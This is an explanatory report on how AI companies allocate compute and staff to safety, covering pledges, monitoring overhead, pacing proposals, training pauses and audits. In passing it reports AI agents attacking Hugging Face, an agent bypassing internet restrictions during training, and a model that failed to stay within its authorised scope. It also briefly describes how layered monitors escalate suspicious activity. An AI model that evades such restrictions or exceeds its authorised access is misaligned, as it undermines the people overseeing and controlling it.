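Companies published more numbers in 2026, but the numbers measure different things. Anthropic's 6 percent figure, from its sample week in July, is a share of research compute. Scripps News reports that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources, depending on the task, go to "safety monitoring". Monitoring what models do is different from researching how to make them safe. The outlet may have combined several measurements under one name, and Anthropic's 6 percent figure for research is better defined.

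OpenAI's figure for August 2026 is again 20 percent, this time for the extra compute used by new monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The overhead is relative to the inference being monitored and varies a great deal with the type of work. As Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out, the figure does not mean that OpenAI gives 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment. The monitoring starts with detectors that use little compute and examine the model's internal activity token by token. When they find something suspicious, they pass the case to AI agents, which examine it with increasingly powerful models.

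The hypothetical lab would need 20 units for monitoring, or 2 percent of its total compute. Under most interpretations, the 2023 pledge would have given at least that much to research every year. Monitoring also requires ongoing compute. It may catch a model that misbehaves today, but it does not necessarily produce a method for controlling a more capable model later.

OpenAI may also have moved resources towards safety when it paused some of its training, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Those resources are separate from the 20 percent overhead, so it would be a mistake to add the two together or treat one as a measure of the other.

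Anthropic has also reported moving staff to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had moved dozens of technical employees by the end of November, mainly from teams working on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

| Figure | What it counts | What it is a share of |
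|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% | Compute promised for superintelligence alignment | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| Anthropic, July 2026: about 6% | Compute for safety research | AI research compute in one week |
| Anthropic, September 2026: 6–12% | "Safety monitoring", according to Scripps News | Computing resources, depending on the task |
| OpenAI, August 2026: about 20% | Extra compute for monitoring | The inference that OpenAI monitors |
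| Anthropic, November 2026: dozens, then more than 100 | Employees moved to safety and security projects | A number of people, not a share |

Moving experienced capability staff to safety work is better evidence of a changed allocation than hiring new safety staff, because the company gives up the capability work they would otherwise have done. Anthropic may have given up less than it seems, however, because it also postponed pretraining of its next model, so some of the pretraining staff might have had less urgent work for a few weeks anyway.

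The new projects also include work that Anthropic has commercial reasons to do. It has built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. This security helps the public if it keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. A count of people moved to "safety and security" does not show how much of their work serves each purpose. It also does not guarantee that they will get chips, which the Superalignment team lacked.

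### How one lab can report 5 percent or 19

Definitions can change a safety share more than most pledges would. The invented lab can report 5 percent if it includes the compute that serves customers in its total, or 8.3 percent if it leaves that compute out. Suppose 40 of the 400 units for customers run classifiers that check traffic for misuse. If the lab relabels these units as safety work, its safety share of all compute rises from 5 to 9 percent without any change in how it uses the compute.

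The company could also count toward its safety share the practice tasks that teach its models to refuse harmful requests. Suppose these tasks take 30 of the 150 units of reinforcement learning.

| What the lab counts as safety | Units | Share of all compute | Share of research and safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its safety projects | 50 | 5% | 8.3% |
| Also monitoring of customers' requests | 90 | 9% | 14.1% |
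| Also training models to refuse harmful requests | 120 | 12% | 18.8% |

The last column uses a total of 640 units, which includes the customer monitoring that the lab has moved into it. Each figure is defensible because both additions reduce real risks. But problems arise when a lab compares this year's figure under a broad definition with last year's under a narrow one, or when a journalist compares labs that use different definitions.

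Safety's share also depends on the period measured. Suppose the lab does all 150 units of pretraining in one quarter and spreads everything else evenly over the year. Safety's share of research and safety compute is then 4.8 percent in that quarter and 11.1 percent in each of the others, even though safety staff use the same number of chips throughout. A figure from one sample week, such as Anthropic's, could therefore be well above or below the company's average for the year.

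A useful pledge would specify what counts as safety work, what total the share refers to, and what period it covers. It would also set a minimum number of chip-hours, so that the company could not meet the pledge just by postponing a training run, which would shrink the total. Staff figures also need clear definitions, because outside estimates of safety staffing depend heavily on which job titles the researcher counts.

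### Why pledges erode

Ambiguous wording makes a pledge easy to abandon, and competition gives companies a reason to abandon it. Suppose two companies, A and B, each earn $100 million and spend 20 percent of their compute on safety. If one cuts its share to 5 percent, it can build a better model and take $30 million of business from the other. The cut also makes a serious accident more likely, which costs each company $15 million on average through new restrictions and lost public trust. The table gives A's earnings and then B's, in millions of dollars.

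| | B keeps 20% | B cuts to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps 20% | 100, 100 | 55, 115 |
| A cuts to 5% | 115, 55 | 70, 70 |

A earns $15 million more by cutting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both cut, neither takes business from the other, but each bears the cost of both increases in risk and ends up $30 million worse off than if both had kept their pledges. The managers of both companies could sincerely prefer that both keep their pledges, and both companies could still end up cutting. The table leaves out the harm an accident would do to people outside the companies.

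A pledge can survive if breaking it harms the company enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one way this could happen. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says other companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top" and accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

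In the example, a company that lost $20 million worth of recruits and customers after cutting its safety share would be $5 million worse off than if it had kept its pledge. But outsiders can punish only the cuts they know about. If they noticed fewer than three in four cuts, the expected penalty would be under $15 million, and cutting would be profitable again. If nobody can measure whether a company keeps its pledge, the pledge gives little protection against competition, even if many people care about it.

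thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts how well recruits convey what they value. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices, so other companies may get a false impression of how much those practices matter to applicants. He also argues that Anthropic takes part in the race to build more capable AI in order to lead the race to the top, and so encourages others to join both.

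Pledges can erode because of competition within a company as well as between companies. The Superalignment team lost an internal contest for chips. Leaders could refuse each of its requests for reasons that seemed good at the time, since a product launch has a date and brings in revenue and a safety experiment can usually wait another quarter. A company could better protect a safety team by assigning it particular chips for several years and requiring the board to approve any reduction.

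### Anthropic's revised policy

A company can also openly rewrite a commitment. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out safeguards for increasingly dangerous models and committed the company to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up. The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

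The change closely fits the two-company example. A company with a large lead can pause without losing $30 million of business to its rival. A company without one would lose the full amount, and the revised policy lets Anthropic continue in that situation. This may be reasonable if a pause by one company would only give the lead to a less careful one, but it means the policy gives the least protection when competition is most intense.

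thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes this change. Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework alongside its main policy, with nothing binding on models it uses internally. thezvi says elsewhere that Anthropic wrote this framework for California's SB 53, which holds a company to whatever its published framework promises. A company that expects legal consequences thus has a reason to promise less in the document that the law can enforce.

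Amodei answered Calvin with examples of choices that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for SB 53, aggressive filtering of biology requests and the delayed release of Mythos. thezvi agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of these choices. The revised policy shows that a voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it, even at a company that has made costly choices for safety. Given those choices, the revision doesn't prove that Anthropic stopped caring about safety.

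Anthropic's latest steps have the same limit. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents them, including the staff moves, as experiments, not permanent commitments, though he hopes to formalise them over time. He also says self-regulation is not enough, because one company that does not comply could endanger the public, and he wants mandatory rules like those for aviation and medicines.

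### A minimum share or required results

A legislature could make a safety share mandatory. In the two-company example, a law that held both companies to 20 percent would keep their earnings at $100 million each, because neither could gain by cutting its share. A minimum share would also protect research whose results nobody can specify in advance, such as research on how to control systems that do not exist yet.

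No country has required AI developers to give safety a minimum share of compute or staff, but India has tried a similar rule for corporate charity. Under a 2013 law, large and profitable Indian companies must spend 2 percent of their average profits on social causes, though at first a company that fell short only had to explain why. Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna found in 2018 that companies that had been spending less than 2 percent raised their spending, while large companies that had been spending more reduced it. A minimum for AI safety might likewise lead the least careful developers to spend more but give the others a reason to do only what the law required.

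A company could also comply only on paper more easily with a safety minimum than with a charity minimum, since a payment to a charity at least leaves the company's accounts. If a law required 10 percent of research and safety compute to go to safety, the invented lab could comply by relabelling its customer monitoring as safety work. A regulator that closed this gap would still have to decide which research counted as safety research. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, warns that much of what a lab could count might also raise capability.

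The other approach is to require a result and let the company work out how much compute and staff it needs to achieve it. OpenAI now does something like this internally. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release to customers. The company looks for evidence that the model behaves as intended, that monitors can detect its mistakes, and that the combined safeguards are sufficient for its capabilities and access. OpenAI says these requirements have slowed its releases.

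This approach ties safety spending to what each model needs. If the invented lab's next model needs 80 units of safety work to pass, the lab must spend 80 units or wait. A minimum of 10 percent of all compute would make the lab spend 100 units even if 80 were enough, and would let it stop at 100 if the model needed 200. Relabelling customer monitoring as "safety" wouldn't help the lab pass, because it doesn't make the model safer.

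But requiring a result works only as well as the test for it, and tests have serious weaknesses. OpenAI's staff decide whether its models pass. An internal advisory group may review their decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, but neither is as independent as a regulator would be. A company that fails a review also faces pressure to change the standard, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. And when nobody knows how to test for a property, such as whether a much more capable model would still accept human control, a rule about results gives the company no reason to study it.

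Combining the two rules would therefore probably work better than using either alone. Regulators could require results for risks they know how to test and a minimum number of chip-hours for research on the others, with published definitions and outside reviewers for doubtful projects. Neither rule limits how quickly capabilities grow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that developers must also slow down so that prevention can keep up. Some safety work takes months of observation, which extra chips may not shorten.

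European rules already address safety resources without setting a number. The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice commits each signatory's management to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk, in proportion to the risks its models pose. The resources listed are staff, money, access to information, and compute. The Code also says that teams evaluating models should have enough compute to run long tests and repeat them.

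Under this provision, a company that promised its safety team chips and then routinely refused the team's requests would struggle to show that the team's resources were appropriate. The European Commission, which can demand information from developers, could ask for the refused requests and the quarterly budgets. But the Code does not define "appropriate", so a company can argue that a small team with few chips is appropriate for the risk as it sees it. Companies can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. Like the Code, the Act does not specify a share of compute or staff for safety.

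## Plans to shift resources when AI research becomes automated

A minimum share for safety would apply every year, whether or not a company's models were becoming more dangerous. Several proposals from 2026 would instead take effect only once AI systems do enough of the work of building their successors to create serious risks, and would then slow that work or move its resources elsewhere. No government has adopted such a plan, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped or delayed some of their own training, which gives some idea of what a company can give up.

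### The letter and the plan that followed

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people had signed by the next day, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

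IFP objected that the signatories had not justified their claims in any detail and that their request could cover many different policies. In August, IFP published a more specific four-step plan.

The first step is to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. These might include research that exceeds a certain speed or targets particular capabilities.

IFP wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, to write the thresholds into guidelines after consulting AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators. A threshold could be a rate, such as how much a company's models improve in a given time. It could also be a particular danger, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break RSA, a widely used form of encryption, or designing an effective biological weapon that someone could make cheaply with commercial equipment. Another threshold could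 measure the harm from incidents in which models misbehaved. IFP offers these as examples and does not propose a number for any of them.

Someone then has to notice when a company crosses a threshold, perhaps with a model that only its own staff use. IFP would place CAISI staff inside the companies and have Congress require incident reports covering internal models. It also wants companies to publish how much research they delegate to AI and how they divide their compute, but it recommends against requiring this. A company close to a threshold could therefore withhold the figures that would show it.

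The last step is to move compute and staff away from the risky research. They could go to wider use of existing AI, to research that makes AI models safer, or to societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm AI might do. Resilience work could include repairing flaws in open-source software or detecting new pathogens early. Greater resilience would also allow society to set its thresholds higher. Crossing a threshold would lead the government and companies to consider moving resources, but would not move them automatically.

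Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed a simpler scheme earlier, in 2023. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its research, and other developers would pause related work until adequate safeguards were in place. IFP instead wants the resources to stay in use, so that the public gets something in return for slower research.

### What the plan leaves undecided

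The plan depends on "incentivizing" companies to move resources, but IFP does not specify which incentive to use. A tax, a subsidy and a licence condition would affect different companies and cost the government different amounts. IFP also leaves open where the resources would do the most good, whether the government should influence that choice, and how long policymakers would have to decide.

The plan also doesn't explain when a company could move its resources back. This depends partly on the kind of threshold. If the threshold is a rate of improvement, a successful slowdown brings the company back below it, and the limit might switch on and off repeatedly. But if the threshold is a capability, such as breaking a common form of encryption, the company can't uncross it once a model has learned to do it, so somebody would have to decide what safeguards were sufficient for the research to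 resume.

IFP recommends preparing such a plan now but not using it, because it does not think the present level of automation justifies a slowdown. It argues that much of the plan's value comes from government and industry working out in advance what they would do. Without a plan, a serious incident could lead politicians to adopt cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres, which would also hold back useful AI. Preparation takes relatively few resources, and much of it, including better security and more expertise in government, would be worthwhile even if automated research proved harmless.

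### Moving 100 units from experiments to customers

Suppose the invented lab crosses a threshold and moves 100 of the 250 units it allocates to experiments to serving customers. Its allocations to pretraining, reinforcement learning and safety work stay the same.

Experiments fall by 40 percent. If progress were proportional to the number of experiments, a 12-month research project would take 20 months. Under the square-root rule from the tax example, it would take about 15 and a half months. The smaller delay is more plausible, because a lab can cancel its least promising experiments first.

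If automated researchers make each unit of experiments twice as productive, the remaining 150 units do as much as 300 did before. Research is then faster than before automation, but much slower than if the lab had kept all 250 units. This is why IFP can say that AI might improve much faster than today even under its plan.

The effect on revenue depends on customers. In a hypothetical example, a unit of compute costs the lab $1 million and earns $2 million when it serves customers, and the lab spends half of any extra revenue on more compute for the following year.

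| | Without the move | With the move |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments in year 1 | 250 units | 150 units |
| Serving customers in year 1 | 400 units | 500 units |
| Revenue in year 1 | $800 million | $1,000 million |
| Extra compute for year 2 | none | 100 units |
| Experiments in year 2, if they get the extra compute | 250 units | 250 units |

By the second year, the lab is again using 250 units of compute for experiments and still has 100 more units for customers than it started with. Moving compute to customers once therefore slows research for a year, then brings in the money to restore it. To slow research for longer, the limit would have to stay in place and cover any compute the lab bought later.

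The $200 million gain assumes that the lab can sell the extra capacity at the old price. That is plausible for one lab while demand for compute exceeds supply, but prices would probably fall if every lab did the same. Rivals that did not slow down are a greater danger. If a newer model from one of them took a fifth of the lab's customers, revenue would fall back to $800 million, leaving no extra money for chips. Investors might also pay less for the company if its next model would be late. IFP says its guidelines should include plans to keep AI companies commercially viable, and this example suggests that the plans would have to cover all the leading companies at once.

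Moving the 100 units to safety would slow research as much as moving them to customers, and it would triple the lab's safety work from 50 units to 150, but it would bring in no revenue. A lab free to choose would therefore have a strong reason to prefer serving customers. There is some evidence that AI systems could make good use of the extra safety compute. IFP cites an Anthropic project on an open safety problem in which the company's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. This evidence is limited because it comes from one project, in which Anthropic tested its own models.

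Serving customers also overlaps with AI research more than the table implies. Some customers are AI developers and could use the extra capacity to build models. The lab's own research agents also run on inference compute, so a rule that rewarded "inference" would have to exclude internal use. Otherwise, the lab could comply by giving its agents more chips.

### Amodei's essays and the 14-day wait

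According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei called for a slowdown in his September essay mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

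He proposed that companies give outside evaluators lasting access to their operations, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian countries. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing it further. Checkpoints would set when a company must wait but, unlike IFP's plan, would not specify how it should use its chips in the meantime.

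In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei wants Congress to consider barring companies from using a new frontier model to develop more advanced ones for the model's first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it keeps the process from speeding itself up too quickly.

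A simple calculation shows how the length of the wait matters. Suppose a lab has just finished a new model and would need 120 days to build the next one without its help. Each new model doubles the speed of research once the lab is allowed to use it, and until then research continues with the older models.

| Waiting period | Days until the first successor | Days until the fourth successor |
|---|---|---|
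| None | 60 | about 113 |
| 14 days | 67 | about 141 |
| 60 days | 90 | 210 |
| 90 days | 105 | 240 |

The 14-day wait delays the first successor by only a week. The fourth, which would have taken seven and a half days, takes about twice as long. A short wait therefore matters little while each model takes months to build, but it matters more as the process speeds up. The doubling is deliberately extreme, and the calculation ignores the fact that a large training run takes weeks no matter how skilled the researchers are. Even the 90-day wait does not stop the acceleration in this example, but it gives people about twice as long to react.

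### The six-week delay

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company had also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the training delay, and that the company would extend it if the work was not finished by January. In the meantime, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

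Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. IFP estimates that the United States leads China by eight months, and six weeks is about a sixth of that lead.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, is more skeptical. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. In its S-1, Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month", and warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. The post accepts that something was probably delayed, since a false statement in the S-1 would carry legal risk.

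It is also unclear how the delay affected Anthropic's use of compute. Six weeks of pretraining at the invented lab would use about 17 units if the lab spread the work evenly over the year. If those units go to safety work during the delay, safety gains compute equal to a third of its annual budget. If they go to experiments, the lab may learn how to train a better model once pretraining starts, so the delay may set back its progress by less than six weeks.

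### What OpenAI was able to stop

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show what a company can interrupt, although they were responses to incidents and dangerous capabilities, not to a threshold for automated research. The pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face attack lasted two weeks (Kahn, August 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

A second pause in September was broader. After an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run on September 20, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters later reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model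 after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

OpenAI does not appear to have published what any of this cost. At its projected 2025 rate, two weeks of all its R&D compute would cost about $350 million. The August pause covered only part of that compute, and the chips could do other work in the meantime, so the direct cost was probably much lower, unless spending had grown a great deal by 2026. Releasing models later and losing customers would cost more, but that is harder to measure. Tech Trenches gives a hint of the size, quoting Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June.

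The August pause was also small compared with what IFP has in mind. Two weeks of reinforcement learning at the invented lab uses about 6 units, or 0.6 percent of its annual compute, so the lab would need about 17 such pauses in a year to free 100 units. The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop training at short notice and continue to serve customers, but they provide little evidence about whether it could keep a large part of its research compute on other work for a year while its rivals carried on.

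### Would automated research really speed things up?

Many critics doubt the danger these plans are meant to address. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a split among experts at a workshop CSET held in July 2025. Some expected automation to speed up AI progress rapidly, while others saw AI research tools as an ordinary extension of existing software. IFP also reports mixed evidence. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

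A plan with thresholds can accommodate this disagreement. People who expect no acceleration have little reason to oppose a well-chosen threshold, because they should expect it never to take effect. IFP hopes that concrete thresholds will help both sides compromise. But the argument works only if the threshold measures acceleration or danger itself. A limit on how much research AI systems do could restrict a company even if automation had only made its work cheaper.

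Slower research could also delay valuable discoveries. Amodei accepts this drawback and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. IFP's plan would partly make up for the delay, because existing models would reach more people sooner. In the invented lab, customers get 25 percent more compute. Whether that justifies waiting longer for a more capable model depends on the use. A hospital that needs help with paperwork may be better off, but a patient who needs a drug that only a more capable model could help discover would be worse off.

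Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts said Amodei's legislation would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Casar renewed his call for a ban. Amodei replies that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, since such a pause would remove the objection about authoritarian states.

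### Competitors at home and abroad

A slowdown by one company may mostly help its competitors. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and that a Google employee, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". A law that applied to every American company would address this problem among them, but not foreign competition.

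IFP responds that the United States can take some time if it first extends its lead. It estimates that American companies have about ten times as much compute as Chinese ones. It thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with measures against copying and theft of American models, could at best extend the lead from eight months to more than two years. Amodei supports similar controls. The lead would still not last. IFP also says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold each year, and at that rate a developer with a tenth of the compute could repeat today's best result in about a year.

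Some opponents suspect that large companies want rules that keep smaller ones out. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said that such rules would let established companies shut out new competitors, and that Amodei had not explained who would supervise the regulators. The investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

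A waiting period for frontier models would not apply to a small company making video tools with older models. It would hold back the leading companies and give their closest rivals time to catch up. Costly audits and licences would favour incumbents much more, because a large company can spread the expense over more revenue. Le Pogam's question about the regulators is harder to answer. IFP shares some of the concern, since one of its criteria is to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

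Competition law is a separate obstacle because it generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. If two labs agreed to hold their experiments to 150 units each, a court could see this as an agreement to delay better products. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. NDTV Profit reports that he suggests limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. A law that limited each company separately would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree with each other.

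### The White House accord and talks with China

Other companies quickly supported the general idea. Sam Altman said he agreed with Amodei's first essay and would match the commitment to outside evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and xAI and Anthropic were both raising large sums to build more capable systems.

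On September 29, President Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor might one day check whether a company had shifted resources as promised, but press accounts of the accord mention no limit on the speed of research and no duty to reallocate resources. Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI.

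Talks with China are also at an early stage. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that after Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. These arrangements let the two governments warn each other about incidents but do not commit either to slow down. Before the summit, IFP proposed using the talks to develop compatible guidelines for automated AI research and to discuss which verification technologies each side would use. American and Chinese companies set a modest precedent in 2024, when both signed a set of safety commitments in Seoul.

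Each government would worry that the other was secretly cheating. It is much easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off than to confirm that its chips are serving customers and not running experiments. IFP expects that, with current technology, a reliable agreement would need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. It warns that without better tools, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing".

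## Checking allocation through disclosure, audits and outside evaluators

Any allocation promise is hard to check, because almost everyone who wants to know whether a company has moved compute or staff works outside it. Governments that can't verify each other's data centres face an extreme version of this problem. Outsiders can start with what a company can't easily hide, such as its employees' job profiles, its research papers and the accounts it gives investors. Anything more precise depends on what the company discloses or whom it lets in.

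### What outsiders can count

In 2026, a Bloomberg columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for figures on their staff. The companies declined, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate how many people worked on safety. Mint, which carried the column, reports that Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4 percent.

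Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It counted generously, including some people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. But such a search misses employees who don't describe their work online, and the columnist calls the result a rough approximation.

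OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 people "materially understates" how many of its staff work on reducing risks. xAI did not respond. Anthropic's objection is plausible, because someone on a reinforcement learning team who spends half the week teaching models to refuse harmful requests might not appear in the count. But even if Glass.ai missed half the safety staff, their share would still be below 7 percent.

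The share of staff working on safety depends on the total number of employees as much as on the number of safety staff. The 11,000 employees include people in sales, law and administration. If only 4,000 of them did research, 373 safety staff would be about 9 percent of the researchers. Staffing can also change faster than LinkedIn profiles. In November, Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects. They would nearly double Glass.ai's estimate for the company, but few of them would have updated their profiles straight away.

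Research papers give some indication of what a company studies. In 2024, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by subject. But the number of papers is a poor measure of resources, since one paper may need a laptop and another a thousand chips. A company that stops publishing its capability research to protect its secrets will also appear to devote a larger share of its research to safety. Financial accounts measure resources better, but estimates based on them, such as Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's compute, don't separate safety from other research.

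### The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose

Companies could publish better figures themselves. In their March 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research and its effects. They rate each metric's feasibility and sensitivity, meaning how much it might harm the company if others saw the result. The table lists the metrics most relevant to allocation.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | What is missing |
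|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for each activity | Moderate to high | High | Systems for classifying jobs |
| Researchers' time on each activity | Moderate | Low to moderate | Tracking software and privacy rules |
| Number of researchers on each team | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | A published summary of existing records |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | High | Moderate | Calculation and reporting |
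| Speed-up from AI, as reported by staff | High | Low | Agreed questions and regular surveys |
| AI performance on research tasks | High | Low | More tasks from safety research |

Developers probably already track their compute closely, because they have to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead. Sorting the jobs into categories is harder. Chan and colleagues suggest that one program could label each job when a researcher submits it, and another could classify the logs of AI agents that staff use. They rate the resulting data as highly sensitive because it would show rivals how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it.

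Their categories for compute are pretraining, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment, with no category for safety. Research on detecting deception and research on faster training would both count as experiments, so a company could publish every figure on the list without revealing what share of its compute goes to safety.

The metric for researchers' time also doesn't record what the work is for. Software would examine researchers' screens and log activities such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing an AI system's output. A shift towards reviewing AI output would be good evidence that AI was taking over more of the research. But a safety researcher and a capability researcher who both spent the afternoon debugging would look identical. To check a safety pledge, somebody would have to label each activity by its purpose,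 using a common definition of safety work that the companies haven't yet agreed on.

Headcount comes closer to measuring allocation, because Chan and colleagues want companies to report it by team. They would exclude business and legal staff, and people who build products on existing models, which would remove the main problem with Glass.ai's estimated total.

To find out whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, a company could compare AI systems' scores on tasks from both, run controlled trials of teams with and without AI, or ask staff on different teams how much time AI saves them. Surveys take far less effort than trials but depend on people's impressions. Existing tests mostly cover software engineering, so developers would need new ones for safety research.

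This comparison can reveal a change that doesn't appear in compute records. The invented lab gives safety 50 of its 600 units of research and safety compute, or 8.3 percent. Suppose AI makes each safety unit 1.2 times as productive and each of the other 550 units twice as productive. The safety units then do as much work as 60 did before, and the others do as much as 1,100 did. Safety's share of the work falls to 5.2 percent, though its share of the compute hasn't changed.

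Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps releasing only totals for the whole industry. This would protect trade secrets, but an industry total could hide one company's cut behind another's increase. They acknowledge that companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation to avoid government intervention. They want independent third parties to help check the results.

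### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The study relied on far more access than any of the outside estimates above. An allocation audit would need some of the same records METR used.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people, who held around 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. A German translation of METR's summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also mentions measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for future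 models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

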